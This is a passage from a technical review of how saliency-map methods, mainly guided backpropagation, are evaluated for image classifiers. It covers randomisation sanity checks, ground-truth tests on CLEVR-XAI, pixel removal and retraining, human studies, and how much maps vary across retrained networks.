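Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants looked most like that output and changed least when the weights were randomised. To explain why an untrained network's maps might show edges, they analysed a very small network that applies one 3 by 3 filter to the image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. The derivative of this network's output with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active units.

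A single row of pixels can show the effect. With the arbitrary filter (−2, 1, 2), each unit computes −2 times the pixel to its left, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the pixel to its right. The row below drops from 6 to 2 in the middle and continues unchanged at both ends.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
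| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the flat parts every unit is active, and each pixel gets a derivative of −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. At the drop, the units centred on pixels 4 and 5 compute −2 and −6, so ReLU switches them off and removes their contribution to the derivative. The edge therefore stands out from a uniform background, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

In this network, every unit receives a signal of +1, so the backward mask blocks nothing and the guided map equals the plain gradient map. Adding layers above with positive and negative random weights makes the two maps differ. With many filters, the plain gradient map then becomes noise while the guided map still shows the picture, as expected from the averaging argument in the previous section. The lines in a guided map can therefore come from the architecture and the image alone.

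### Which layers' learning survives

The guided maps of a fully random VGG-16 reproduce every fine detail of the photograph, while those of a trained one leave parts of it out. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie and colleagues traced this difference to particular layers by mixing trained and random weights. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, followed by three fully connected layers. In one series of experiments, they loaded the trained weights from the first layer up to a chosen one and left all later layers random. In another, they loaded the trained weights everywhere except in one layer, which they left random.

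| Layers with random weights | Guided map of the tabby cat |
| --- | --- |
| All | The whole photograph in fine detail |
| All above the first layer of group 5 | Almost the same as in the fully trained network |
| Only the first layer of group 1 | Blurry |
| Only the first layer of group 3 | Clean, with much of the background |
| Only the first layer of group 5 | Clean, without the background |

Loading more trained convolutional layers removed more of the photograph from the map. After the first layer of group 5, the map hardly changed, whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. A guided map therefore reflects what the convolutional layers learned, especially the early and middle ones. It shows hardly any of what the fully connected layers learned about combining features into classes.

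Much of this follows from how guided backpropagation produces a map. The last step of the backward pass adds up first-layer filters, so the map has crisp edges if those filters are trained and smudges if they are random. The rest follows from the previous section, because the other convolutional layers filter out patches of the image, and different signals from the fully connected layers become almost alike on the way back.

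The single-layer experiments probably exaggerate the first layer's importance, because random weights there also feed meaningless input to all the trained layers above, and the whole network stops working, whereas random weights in a fully connected layer leave the layers below it intact. The series that loads trained weights from the bottom up avoids this problem because its trained layers always receive the input they were trained for. It supports the same conclusion about the fully connected layers. Both series used one photograph, and Nie and colleagues compared the maps by eye.

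This limits what someone can learn from a guided map. The map could change if training on a biased dataset gave the early layers a new texture detector, but it would probably look the same if the bias lay in how the last layers weigh features the network already had. Suppose two hospitals use the same convolutional layers and train only the fully connected layers on their own patients. One network might base its diagnosis on the lesion and the other on a ruler next to it, yet both guided maps could show both objects.

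### Random, standard and robust networks

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) used guided backpropagation to compare networks with and without adversarial training, rather than to explain single decisions. Each step of adversarial training alters the images slightly in the direction that raises the network's error, then trains on the altered images. This makes the network harder to fool but a little less accurate. Their ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 71.5 per cent. When images were given small alterations designed to cause errors, the ordinary network withstood them in 0.8 per cent of cases and the adversarially trained one in 81 per cent.

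The guided maps of the two networks both showed the main object, but the robust network's map left out fine texture, such as the veins of an insect's wing or the hair of a dog. Because Adebayo and colleagues had reported that guided maps don't depend on the weights, Itazuri and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with random, ordinary and adversarially trained weights. They found that the three kinds of weights produced very different guided maps and concluded that they could not reproduce the earlier result. The bug in the earlier code probably explains the discrepancy.

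The maps suggested that the robust network relies less on fine texture than the ordinary one, but maps can differ for no good reason. Itazuri and colleagues therefore tested this interpretation in another way. They applied a median filter, which removes weak edges and noise but keeps strong edges, to the test photographs. As they applied it more times, the robust network overtook the ordinary one in accuracy. They also used photographs whose texture had been replaced with that of paintings while the shapes remained. The robust ResNet-50 classified 11.1 per cent of these correctly, against 6.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Both results fit the interpretation, so in this case guided backpropagation pointed to a real difference between two trained networks.

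One would also expect this kind of difference to survive, because a change in the first layer appears directly in the strokes of a guided map. The robust network's first-layer filters had smaller values, and Itazuri and colleagues take this to mean that the network reacts less to weak edges and textures. They accept that guided maps hardly depend on the class, but say that this doesn't matter for their purpose. They recommend comparing a guided map with one from another network, such as a random one, rather than judging it in isolation. I think this is the most useful practical advice to come out of the dispute, because comparison with a random network shows which parts of the map would be there without training.

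### Whether the task decides the result

Adebayo and colleagues treat similar maps from the trained and random networks as evidence against a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that both maps may be right. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map could highlight nothing else. The same may happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object. A fair test needs a task in which a trained network should ignore something that an untrained network would not.

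They express this in the language of causal inference. Write S(x; Mₜ) for the map of image x in a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) for the map in a random network. They define the effect of training on the map as an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Adebayo and colleagues in effect looked only at ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit. If the difference is near zero for these tasks but large for others, the method does respond to training, but tests on ordinary tasks would not show this.

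Yona and Greenfeld randomly chose half of the MNIST images, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to say whether an image was complete. For a complete digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from that of a random network. Next they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation maps and plain gradient maps both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

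They obtained a similar result with photographs. They divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups, one including acorn and espresso and the other including wok and baboon. Each image showed a picture from each group side by side, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, the guided map of the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from the same network before fine-tuning covered both.

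These experiments are good evidence that guided maps can reflect learning, and they agree with the layer-by-layer results. A ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, at the end, so it probably learns to ignore the baboon mostly in its convolutional layers. In an ordinary photograph with one object, the convolutional layers don't need to suppress the object, and training changes the map much less.

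Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, because the task influences both the network and the kind of image. I don't think that is quite the right word, because the test compares two networks on the same image, so the task can't influence the map through the image. Their experiments show that the size of the effect depends on the task. The practical lesson is the same, but this means the earlier comparison was valid for the tasks it used and only the general conclusion was too broad.

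Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, since both pass on the new tasks. That goes further than their evidence. A method passes if its map changes on one suitable task, but that doesn't cancel a failure on another. The single-object explanation also can't account for the result of Khakzar and colleagues, whose guided maps hardly changed with the class even in photographs with several kinds of object. The results are compatible because a map can change with the training and still stay the same for every class. Yona and Greenfeld say that the modified test may be too weak to separate the many methods now in use.

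A related objection is that random filters preserve a good deal of information about an image, so a method isn't necessarily defective if it produces a recognisable map of a random network. Itazuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers left all the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network random and trained only the fully connected ones. The network still classified 12 per cent of the images correctly, where guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Adebayo and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reply that a map that doesn't depend on the weights might still describe what the architecture contributes, but that one should use it only where knowledge of the architecture is enough, which it isn't for finding faults in a trained network.

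### What remains when the top layers are random

Cascading randomisation begins at the output and takes many steps to reach the layers that process the image. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in 2023 that this procedure preserves much of the signal. The layers below the randomised ones still compute exactly what they did before, so units that were highly active stay highly active and will probably contribute a lot to the random layer above them.

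If two units have activations of 10 and 1, and each connects to a unit above through a weight drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the first unit's contribution is larger in absolute size in about 94 per cent of draws. A method that ranks units by the size of their contributions will usually, and correctly, rank these two in the same order before and after randomisation, because the order of the contributions hasn't changed. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore to be expected, even from a good method.

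This objection weakens any claim that the maps should have nothing in common after the first few steps, but it isn't a full defense of guided backpropagation. The random weights have random signs, so a unit that used to support the class may now count against it. The plain gradient map reflects this change, but the guided map mostly doesn't, because the backward mask removes negative signals. The objection also doesn't apply once every layer is random. At that point, the guided map of VGG-16 differs from the trained network's map by showing more of the photograph.

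RectGrad selects units by the product of activation and signal, so highly active units are more likely to be selected when their signal is positive. I therefore expect Binder's argument to apply more to RectGrad than to guided backpropagation. But stable activations alone can't explain why RectGrad's maps didn't change when the later weights were randomized, because DeepLIFT also uses contributions and its maps did change.

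### Scores, signs and the final multiplication

Binder and colleagues also argued that similarity scores can mislead. A method passes the test when its maps for trained and random weights have low similarity. This criterion favours noisy maps, as it also did when Nie and colleagues compared maps between classes. The test can show that a map fails to respond to the weights, but not that it responds in the right way.

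SSIM can overstate the similarity of clean maps because two blank windows count as identical and score 1. If two maps are blank in the same 80 per cent of windows and have nothing in common in the rest, their average score is still about 0.8. Noisy maps have no blank windows to raise their score in this way. The random-noise check by Adebayo and colleagues could not reveal this problem because it involved no clean maps. Their results on Inception v3 do give reason for caution, though, since Grad-CAM had the highest SSIM scores along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, yet they concluded from the other evidence that Grad-CAM passes.

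Khakzar and colleagues used an edge-based measure and found that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class, so the case against the method doesn't depend on SSIM alone. But I would not rank methods by small differences in their SSIM scores.

Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early version of the study in 2018, objecting that maps showing only absolute values hide changes of sign. This is a fair objection for Integrated Gradients, whose signed values lost all correlation with the original map while the outline of the bird was still visible. It helps guided backpropagation much less, since that method removes negative signals inside the network, before the map is drawn. Rescaling can still hide differences between guided maps, such as the differences in average brightness that Gu and Tresp found between classes. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map before comparing it, and they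 acknowledge that this may hide special properties of some methods.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, examined another final step. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a blank baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with and without this multiplication, using ten random draws per layer. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and the SSIM score was about half as high. The image had therefore been entering the map through the multiplication.

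The same method behaved differently on text, so results from photographs may not hold for other kinds of data. In a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, the maps changed as soon as the top layer became random, with or without the multiplication. The network represents each word by many numbers, and the map adds up the importance of all of them, so the positive and negative values probably cancel out.

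Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that it and Guided Grad-CAM fail the test anyway, and cite Sixt and colleagues for the reason. The original form of RectGrad does multiply by the image, so the masking inside the network and the multiplication at the end should each preserve the picture when the weights are random. Brocki and Chung's version removes only the multiplication.

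### Repaired tests and recent results

Hedström and colleagues have proposed two repairs to the randomisation test. One averages the maps over slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method no longer benefits from being noisy. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using similarity scores.

Guided backpropagation might do rather well on the second version. In the experiments with VGG-16, maps from the random network showed much of the photograph that maps from the trained network left out, and the added detail would probably count as greater complexity. A good score would correctly indicate that the map depends on the convolutional layers. It would not show that the map depends on the layers that choose the class, because the test randomises all the layers at once and cannot separate their effects.

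Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested related methods. In a 2025 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, random weights brought RectGrad's maps closer to the photograph, which shows the same partial dependence that Nie and colleagues had seen for guided backpropagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) evaluates guided backpropagation and deconvolution, but its main comparison covers object location, pixel removal and small changes to the image, and does not randomise weights.

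*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) brings a new idea to the test itself. It treats a backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a certain probability, and compares the routes in two networks instead of their maps. If p and q are the probabilities of a route in the two networks, the distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q))

where the sum runs over all routes. H is 0 if the routes and their probabilities are the same and 1 if the networks share no route. Suppose one network sends everything to a pixel through hidden unit 1, and another sends everything to the same pixel through hidden unit 2. Their maps are identical, but H is 1.

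When layers were randomised cumulatively from the top of the network down, this distance rose sharply at the first layer and then stayed near the level of a fully random network. The maps could still look similar. In a vision transformer with all its weights randomised, one version of LRP produced a map that had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original. Across images, the distance between the routes was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

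The distances cover the plain gradient and a family of LRP rules, so they provide no direct evidence about guided backpropagation. *Playing the Network Backward* states that the maps themselves still fail, which matters because a person who uses a saliency map sees only the map. The result does suggest that a backward pass can depend heavily on the trained weights in its intermediate steps and lose most of that dependence when it adds up the routes that end at each pixel.

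## Tests against known answers, removed pixels and human judgement

A saliency map can be almost independent of a network's upper layers and still highlight the right pixels. Testing whether it does requires a standard for which pixels are right. Researchers have used artificial scenes in which only certain objects can matter, the damage done by removing the highlighted pixels, and people's judgement of the maps. The results for guided backpropagation conflict, mostly because these tests measure different things.

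### Questions about a single object

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier used. It may recognise a cow partly by the grass, in which case a map that highlights the grass is correct. Kim and colleagues' random patch provided pixels known to be irrelevant, but none known to be relevant. Arras, Osman and Samek provided both in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). They generated 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network had to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The background holds no useful information, and which object in a scene is relevant depends on the question.

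The network used by Arras and colleagues answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 single-object questions correctly. They made maps to explain the answers the network gave, but scored only the maps for correct answers, because a wrong answer may be based on the wrong object. In one scene, the network answered that a yellow ball was brown. Almost none of any method's map fell on the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the network had based its answer on a brown cylinder.

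They used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the N brightest pixels that lie on the target, where N is the number of pixels the target covers. If a target covers 400 pixels and 200 of the 400 brightest pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.5. The average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a random map would get about 0.03 on either score.

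| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy for the target | Mass on all objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
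| Random map | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Guided backpropagation found the target better than the plain gradient did, and deconvolution did much worse than either. The order was similar for 100,000 harder questions, which involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations. On the harder questions without counting, the rank accuracy for the objects the question singles out was 0.50 for guided backpropagation, 0.28 for the plain gradient and 0.17 for deconvolution.

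The exact scores depend on tuning. For each method, Arras and colleagues tried several variants and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and reported whichever scored best on the single-object questions. For mass accuracy, the best ways of combining channels squared the values, which gives the strongest pixels a larger share of the total. If one pixel on the target has the value 3 and nine pixels elsewhere have the value 1, squaring raises the target's share from 25 to 50 per cent. Rank accuracy is the safer comparison because squaring a finished map does not change the order of its pixels.

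Tuning also helped some methods more than others. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures when it started from a black image, as its inventors had done, instead of an average grey one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy fell by at least 0.10 with the noise level and number of copies its inventors recommend. Guided backpropagation has no numerical settings to tune, so its score is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

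Guided backpropagation's lead over the plain gradient also depends on the size of the object. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient had higher mass accuracy (0.82 against 0.76), but guided backpropagation had higher rank accuracy (0.63 against 0.55). The plain gradient's speckle does the most harm when the target is small, because more of it falls on the background.

### Why guided backpropagation finds the right object

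Image recovery alone can't explain guided backpropagation's results here, because a method that only traced edges would outline every object in the scene, whatever the question. The average scene has 6.5 objects, and the target makes up about 16 per cent of their pixels. Guided backpropagation put 0.72 of its brightness on objects and 0.58 on the target, so the target received about four fifths of the brightness that fell on objects.

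The result is surprising at first. The experiments with random weights showed that guided maps of VGG-16 reflect almost nothing from the fully connected layers. But the network that Arras and colleagues used must select the object in its fully connected layers, because its convolutional layers never receive the question.

The design of those layers probably explains the difference. The Relation Network pairs every position in the last convolutional grid with every other and attaches the question to each pair. It passes each pair separately through four fully connected layers, then sums the results and classifies the sum. If neither position in a pair belongs to the object the question is about, the units that process the pair can stay inactive, and the forward mask then blocks the signal to those positions. In VGG-16, every unit in the first fully connected layer receives input from the whole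 image, so an inactive unit does not block the signal to just one region.

CLEVR-XAI also varies the question but evaluates maps only for the answer the network gave, so it does not test whether a method produces different maps for different answers to the same question. A new question changes the network's activations, which determine the forward mask, but explaining a different answer to the same question would not change them. Guided backpropagation could therefore do well on CLEVR-XAI and still produce nearly the same map for "metal" and "rubber".

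Arras and colleagues think researchers may expect too much class sensitivity from ordinary image classifiers. Such a network detects the features of everything in the picture and weighs them for each class only in its final layer, which is why Arras and colleagues are not surprised that maps for different classes look alike. This is a reasonable defence of highlighting the same objects for several classes, but it does not justify a map that hides which features count for or against a class, since the weights in the final layer distinguish the two.

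The best version of LRP in the test by Arras and colleagues used the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that the later layers lose nearly all influence on the map under this rule. Arras and colleagues could not confirm any harm from this in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may matter mainly in much deeper ones. But their scores might not reveal the harm, because in a network that processes positions separately, the later layers can still control the brightness of each region, if not the pattern inside it, and brightness is enough to pick out the right object. A good score therefore supports using a map to find which object the network used, but not which features of that object decided the answer.

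Grad-CAM shows the opposite combination. Its maps change when the network's weights are randomized, but it came last in mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the way it averages derivatives over all positions. Low resolution must also play a part, because the last convolutional grid in this network is only 7 by 7. One cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small object covers 189. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's.

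The masks are an imperfect standard because they leave out shadows, which the network could use to judge an object's shape. Arras and colleagues tested their main assumption, that the network relies mostly on the target object, with questions about colour, which it can answer only from the object itself. On these questions, guided backpropagation's mass accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and its rank accuracy from 0.53 to 0.56. The small increases suggest that the assumption also holds for the other questions.

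### Masking every ReLU or only the convolutional ones

Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when Arras and colleagues applied its rule at every ReLU than when they applied it only in the convolutional layers. In mass accuracy, this difference is as large as the method's lead over the plain gradient. Results for "guided backpropagation" may therefore not be comparable across papers that don't say which version they used.

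Deconvolution showed the reverse effect. It scored about 0.15 higher with its rule only in the convolutional layers, and close to zero with the rule everywhere. This fits the explanation above, because deconvolution ignores the forward mask and so sends signal through units in the fully connected layers that are inactive for the question. Restricting the rule to the convolutional layers restores the ordinary forward mask in the fully connected layers, where the network selects the object.

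The network also puts deconvolution at a disadvantage because it has no max-pooling, and therefore no switches to guide the signal. Deconvolution's low score is good evidence of how it performs in networks of this kind, but it might do better in VGG-16.

### Altering pixels in order of importance

Another way to test a map is to alter the pixels it highlights and see whether the network's prediction gets worse. Pixel flipping starts with the pixels the map ranks as most important and records the class score after each step. The score falls faster with a better map. Samek and colleagues extended the method from single pixels to small regions.

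Suppose a class has a score of 10, and a tester alters three regions of the image in the order a map ranks them. With one map, the score falls to 6, 4 and 3. With another, it falls to 9, 8 and 3. The final score is the same, but the four scores average 5.75 for the first map and 7.5 for the second, so the first map ranks the regions better. A random order provides a baseline, and a search for the most damaging order shows how well a map could do.

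Pixel flipping directly measures how changing pixels affects the network's output, without assuming that the network relied on the object. Its weakness is that the altered images are unlike the training images. A grey square on a dog's face removes the face but also adds four sharp edges, and the score may fall for either reason. This matters for guided backpropagation because damaging an object's outlines is likely to disrupt any classifier, so a map that only traced edges could do better than a random one.

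Researchers still use the test. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies it to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and also measures how much of each map lies inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. The paper evaluates the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and several versions of LRP, but none of the three masking rules at ReLUs.

In the vision transformer, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on both measures. The share of the map inside the object rose from 0.41 to 0.52, and the area under the curve for the first 20 per cent of pixels, where lower is better, fell from 8.08 to 7.02. But the map with the largest share inside the object, 0.71, had an area of 7.48, while a version of LRP with a share of 0.64 had an area of 6.43. *Playing the Network Backward* attributes this to its best-localised maps concentrating on the dominant routes through the network, which can remove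 evidence outside the object that the network uses. RectGrad's threshold could have the same effect, so a map that lies mostly inside the object is not necessarily more accurate than one that extends beyond it.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2019 because pixel flipping creates images unlike those the network was trained on. They replace the pixels ranked most important in every training and test image with the average colour, then train a new network on the altered training images so that the test images resemble its training data. If its accuracy is much lower than that of a network trained on images with randomly chosen gaps, the removed pixels contained information needed for classification.

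By this test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. That contradicts CLEVR-XAI, where guided backpropagation did far better than a random map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such conflicts as common in the field. It also cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

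Arras and colleagues object that remove-and-retrain tests a different network from the one the map is supposed to explain. This matters when an image contains more evidence than a network needs. If a network recognises cats by their faces, a correct map highlights the face. After the face is removed from every training image, the new network can learn to recognise cats by their tails and may be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test even though it correctly showed what the original network used. Photographs contain a lot of spare evidence. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, a retrained network still classified about 64 per cent of ImageNet images correctly.

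A further problem mainly affects maps with clear outlines. If a map traces a bicycle and the tester paints the highlighted pixels grey, the grey area is shaped like a bicycle, and the new network can learn to recognise this shape. Removing random pixels leaves no such clue, so guided backpropagation could score worse than random because its map is sharp, even if it highlights the pixels the original network used.

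### RectGrad on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues evaluated RectGrad with remove-and-retrain and with keep-and-retrain, which replaces the least important pixels instead. They replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and trained three new networks for each method at each level. The scores below summarise the results over all levels, and lower is better in both columns.

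| Method | Removing the top pixels | Keeping the top pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The first column is the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy of the new networks. The second is the area over the curve, roughly 1 minus the average accuracy. Removing and keeping pixels are equivalent when the order is random, so the two random scores add up to 1. Networks trained on the pixels that RectGrad ranked highest averaged about 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for guided backpropagation and 56 per cent for random pixels.

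In the first column, removing the top pixels lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points more than random removal for RectGrad, and by 0.6 points more for guided backpropagation. The table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. If the standard deviation were one point, the difference between two methods, each averaged over 15 networks, would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Chance could then easily explain the 0.6-point difference for guided backpropagation, but probably not the 1.8-point difference for RectGrad.

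Even RectGrad's advantage in the first column may have little to do with its thresholds. Multiplying the plain gradient by the image lowers the score from 0.5568 to 0.5408, almost as good as the 0.5385 of RectGrad, which also ends with this multiplication. Kim and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the multiplication gives mid-grey pixels a score near zero and tends to rank very dark and very bright ones highly. If the constant that replaces removed pixels is also close to mid-grey, replacing the highly ranked pixels changes the image a lot and replacing the others changes it little. The multiplication would then improve both scores regardless of what the network had learned.

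This explanation cannot account for RectGrad's lead in the second column, where it scores 0.3382 and gradient times input scores 0.4176. The highest-ranked pixels clearly contain a lot of information about the class, but this does not prove that the original network used them. A network trained on only the outlines of objects would probably do well too, because outlines show the objects' shapes. Clear edges could therefore help a map when the tester keeps its top pixels, even though they could harm it when the tester removes them. Adding an ordinary edge detector to the table would show how much of RectGrad's score comes from edges alone.

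Kim and colleagues thresholded the competing maps here, as they did in the random-patch experiment. Thresholding sets many pixels to zero, so they cannot be ranked against each other. If only 5 per cent of a map's pixels are above zero, half of the pixels in the top 10 per cent are there because of how the program breaks ties. This may help to explain why several methods score so close to random, and it makes the comparison with RectGrad harder to interpret.

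### What people can tell from a sharp map

In the *Grad-CAM* paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. They chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes, made maps for each class, and asked 43 online workers to name the class from the map. The workers saw maps for 90 image-class pairs. Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent accuracy.

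| Map | Class named correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 44 per cent |
| Deconvolution | 53 per cent |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61 per cent |
| Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM | about 60 per cent |

People learned almost nothing about the class from the guided and deconvolution maps. This agrees with what Khakzar and colleagues found, that the outlines in guided maps hardly change when the class does. Multiplying the maps by Grad-CAM helped, but people still gave the wrong answer about four times in ten.

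The study shows more about class sensitivity than about which pixels the network used. A map could be perfectly accurate and still confuse people if the network recognised a horse by its rider. An inaccurate map can also look convincing. In a typical photograph, the main object is in focus near the centre and the background is blurred, so most of the strong edges belong to the object. If 90 per cent of them do, an edge detector would put about 90 per cent of its output on the object. Viewers would see a good explanation, and the output would also score well in a test of object location. Arras and colleagues note that even a rule that always points to the centre of the image does well in tests that check whether a map's brightest pixel lies on the object.

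This is a problem for any comparison that counts pixels inside a bounding box or asks people which map looks best. CLEVR-XAI is more informative because its scenes contain several objects with equally sharp edges in random places, and a method has to distinguish between them.

Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 54 workers maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so people could pick out the better network from the maps even though both networks made the same predictions.

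The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps were crisper, and the crispness could have come from the filter size rather than from anything the network had learned. AlexNet's first layer has filters of 11 by 11 pixels that move four pixels at a time, while those of VGG-16 are 3 by 3 and move one pixel at a time. According to Nie and colleagues' analysis, small, overlapping filters give clearer guided maps even when the weights are random. Repeating the comparison with random weights in both networks would show whether people still preferred VGG-16 when neither network had learned anything.

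## How much the maps change when the network is trained again

Retraining a network on the same images can change its saliency maps, even when each map highlights the pixels its network used. Anyone using them to learn about the images needs to know how much the maps change. Woerl and colleagues measured this in 2023 for the plain gradient and several other methods. There is less evidence on guided backpropagation, and it is harder to interpret, since a map may stay the same only because it copies the image.

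### Thirty networks that differ only by chance

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, varying only the initial weights and the random choices during training. The architectures were VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, and the datasets were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The 30 ResNet-18 networks trained on Imagenette classified between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent of the validation images correctly, so accuracy gives little reason to trust one network's map over another's.

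For each image, they computed the mean and the standard deviation of every pixel's value across the 30 maps. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the mean map, σ is the map of standard deviations, and the bars stand for length, as before. If every pixel had the value 3 in half the networks and −1 in the other half, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 2 and the ratio 0.5.

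| Method | Lowest and highest average ratio |
| --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 to 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 to 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 to 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 to 3.17 |

SHAP divides the score among the pixels by a rule from game theory, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the image. For the plain gradient, the noise was roughly twice as large as the shared part. If the noise in different networks is independent, two networks' maps have a cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the shared part to the noise. The similarity is 0.26 for a ratio of 0.59 and 0.91 for a ratio of 3.17.

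Thirty unrelated maps would still give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, because their mean does not cancel completely. The plain gradient's ratio is clearly above this, so its maps have something in common.

Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, so the relevant baseline for its scores is Integrated Gradients, not the plain gradient. Smoothing raised the ratio for all three architectures on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette it made almost no difference for two and lowered it from 0.58 to 0.47 for ResNet-101. Smoothing can therefore make a map look much less speckled without making it vary less from one network to the next.

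Grad-CAM's lead may be partly an artefact of the measure. The method ends with a ReLU, so its values are never negative and cannot cancel out in the mean. If every pixel of every map were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.73, even though the maps would have nothing in common. Only two of the six top-layer scores exceed that. Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking of methods with SSIM, but on only four images.

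They also searched by hand for images on which the networks disagreed most. For a photograph of a golf ball, two plain gradient maps highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. Such examples show how much the maps can differ, but not how often they differ this much.

### Depth, width and the order of the batches

To find out what affects the ratio, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks of each design on Fashion MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as one would expect if the gradient averages over many paths, and was lower in deeper networks.

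Adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered the ratio considerably. The simplest networks without either had by far the highest ratios. Training those networks is a convex problem, so different runs should learn nearly the same function. With ReLU, many different sets of weights can be about equally accurate. Woerl and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but could also be explained by small numerical errors being amplified.

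In another experiment, they gave all the ResNet-18 networks the same initial weights and left the rest of the training random. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so both the initial weights and the other randomness in training contribute to the changes in the maps. The 0.694 differs from the 0.589 they report for ResNet-18 on Imagenette, so the comparison is valid only within this experiment.

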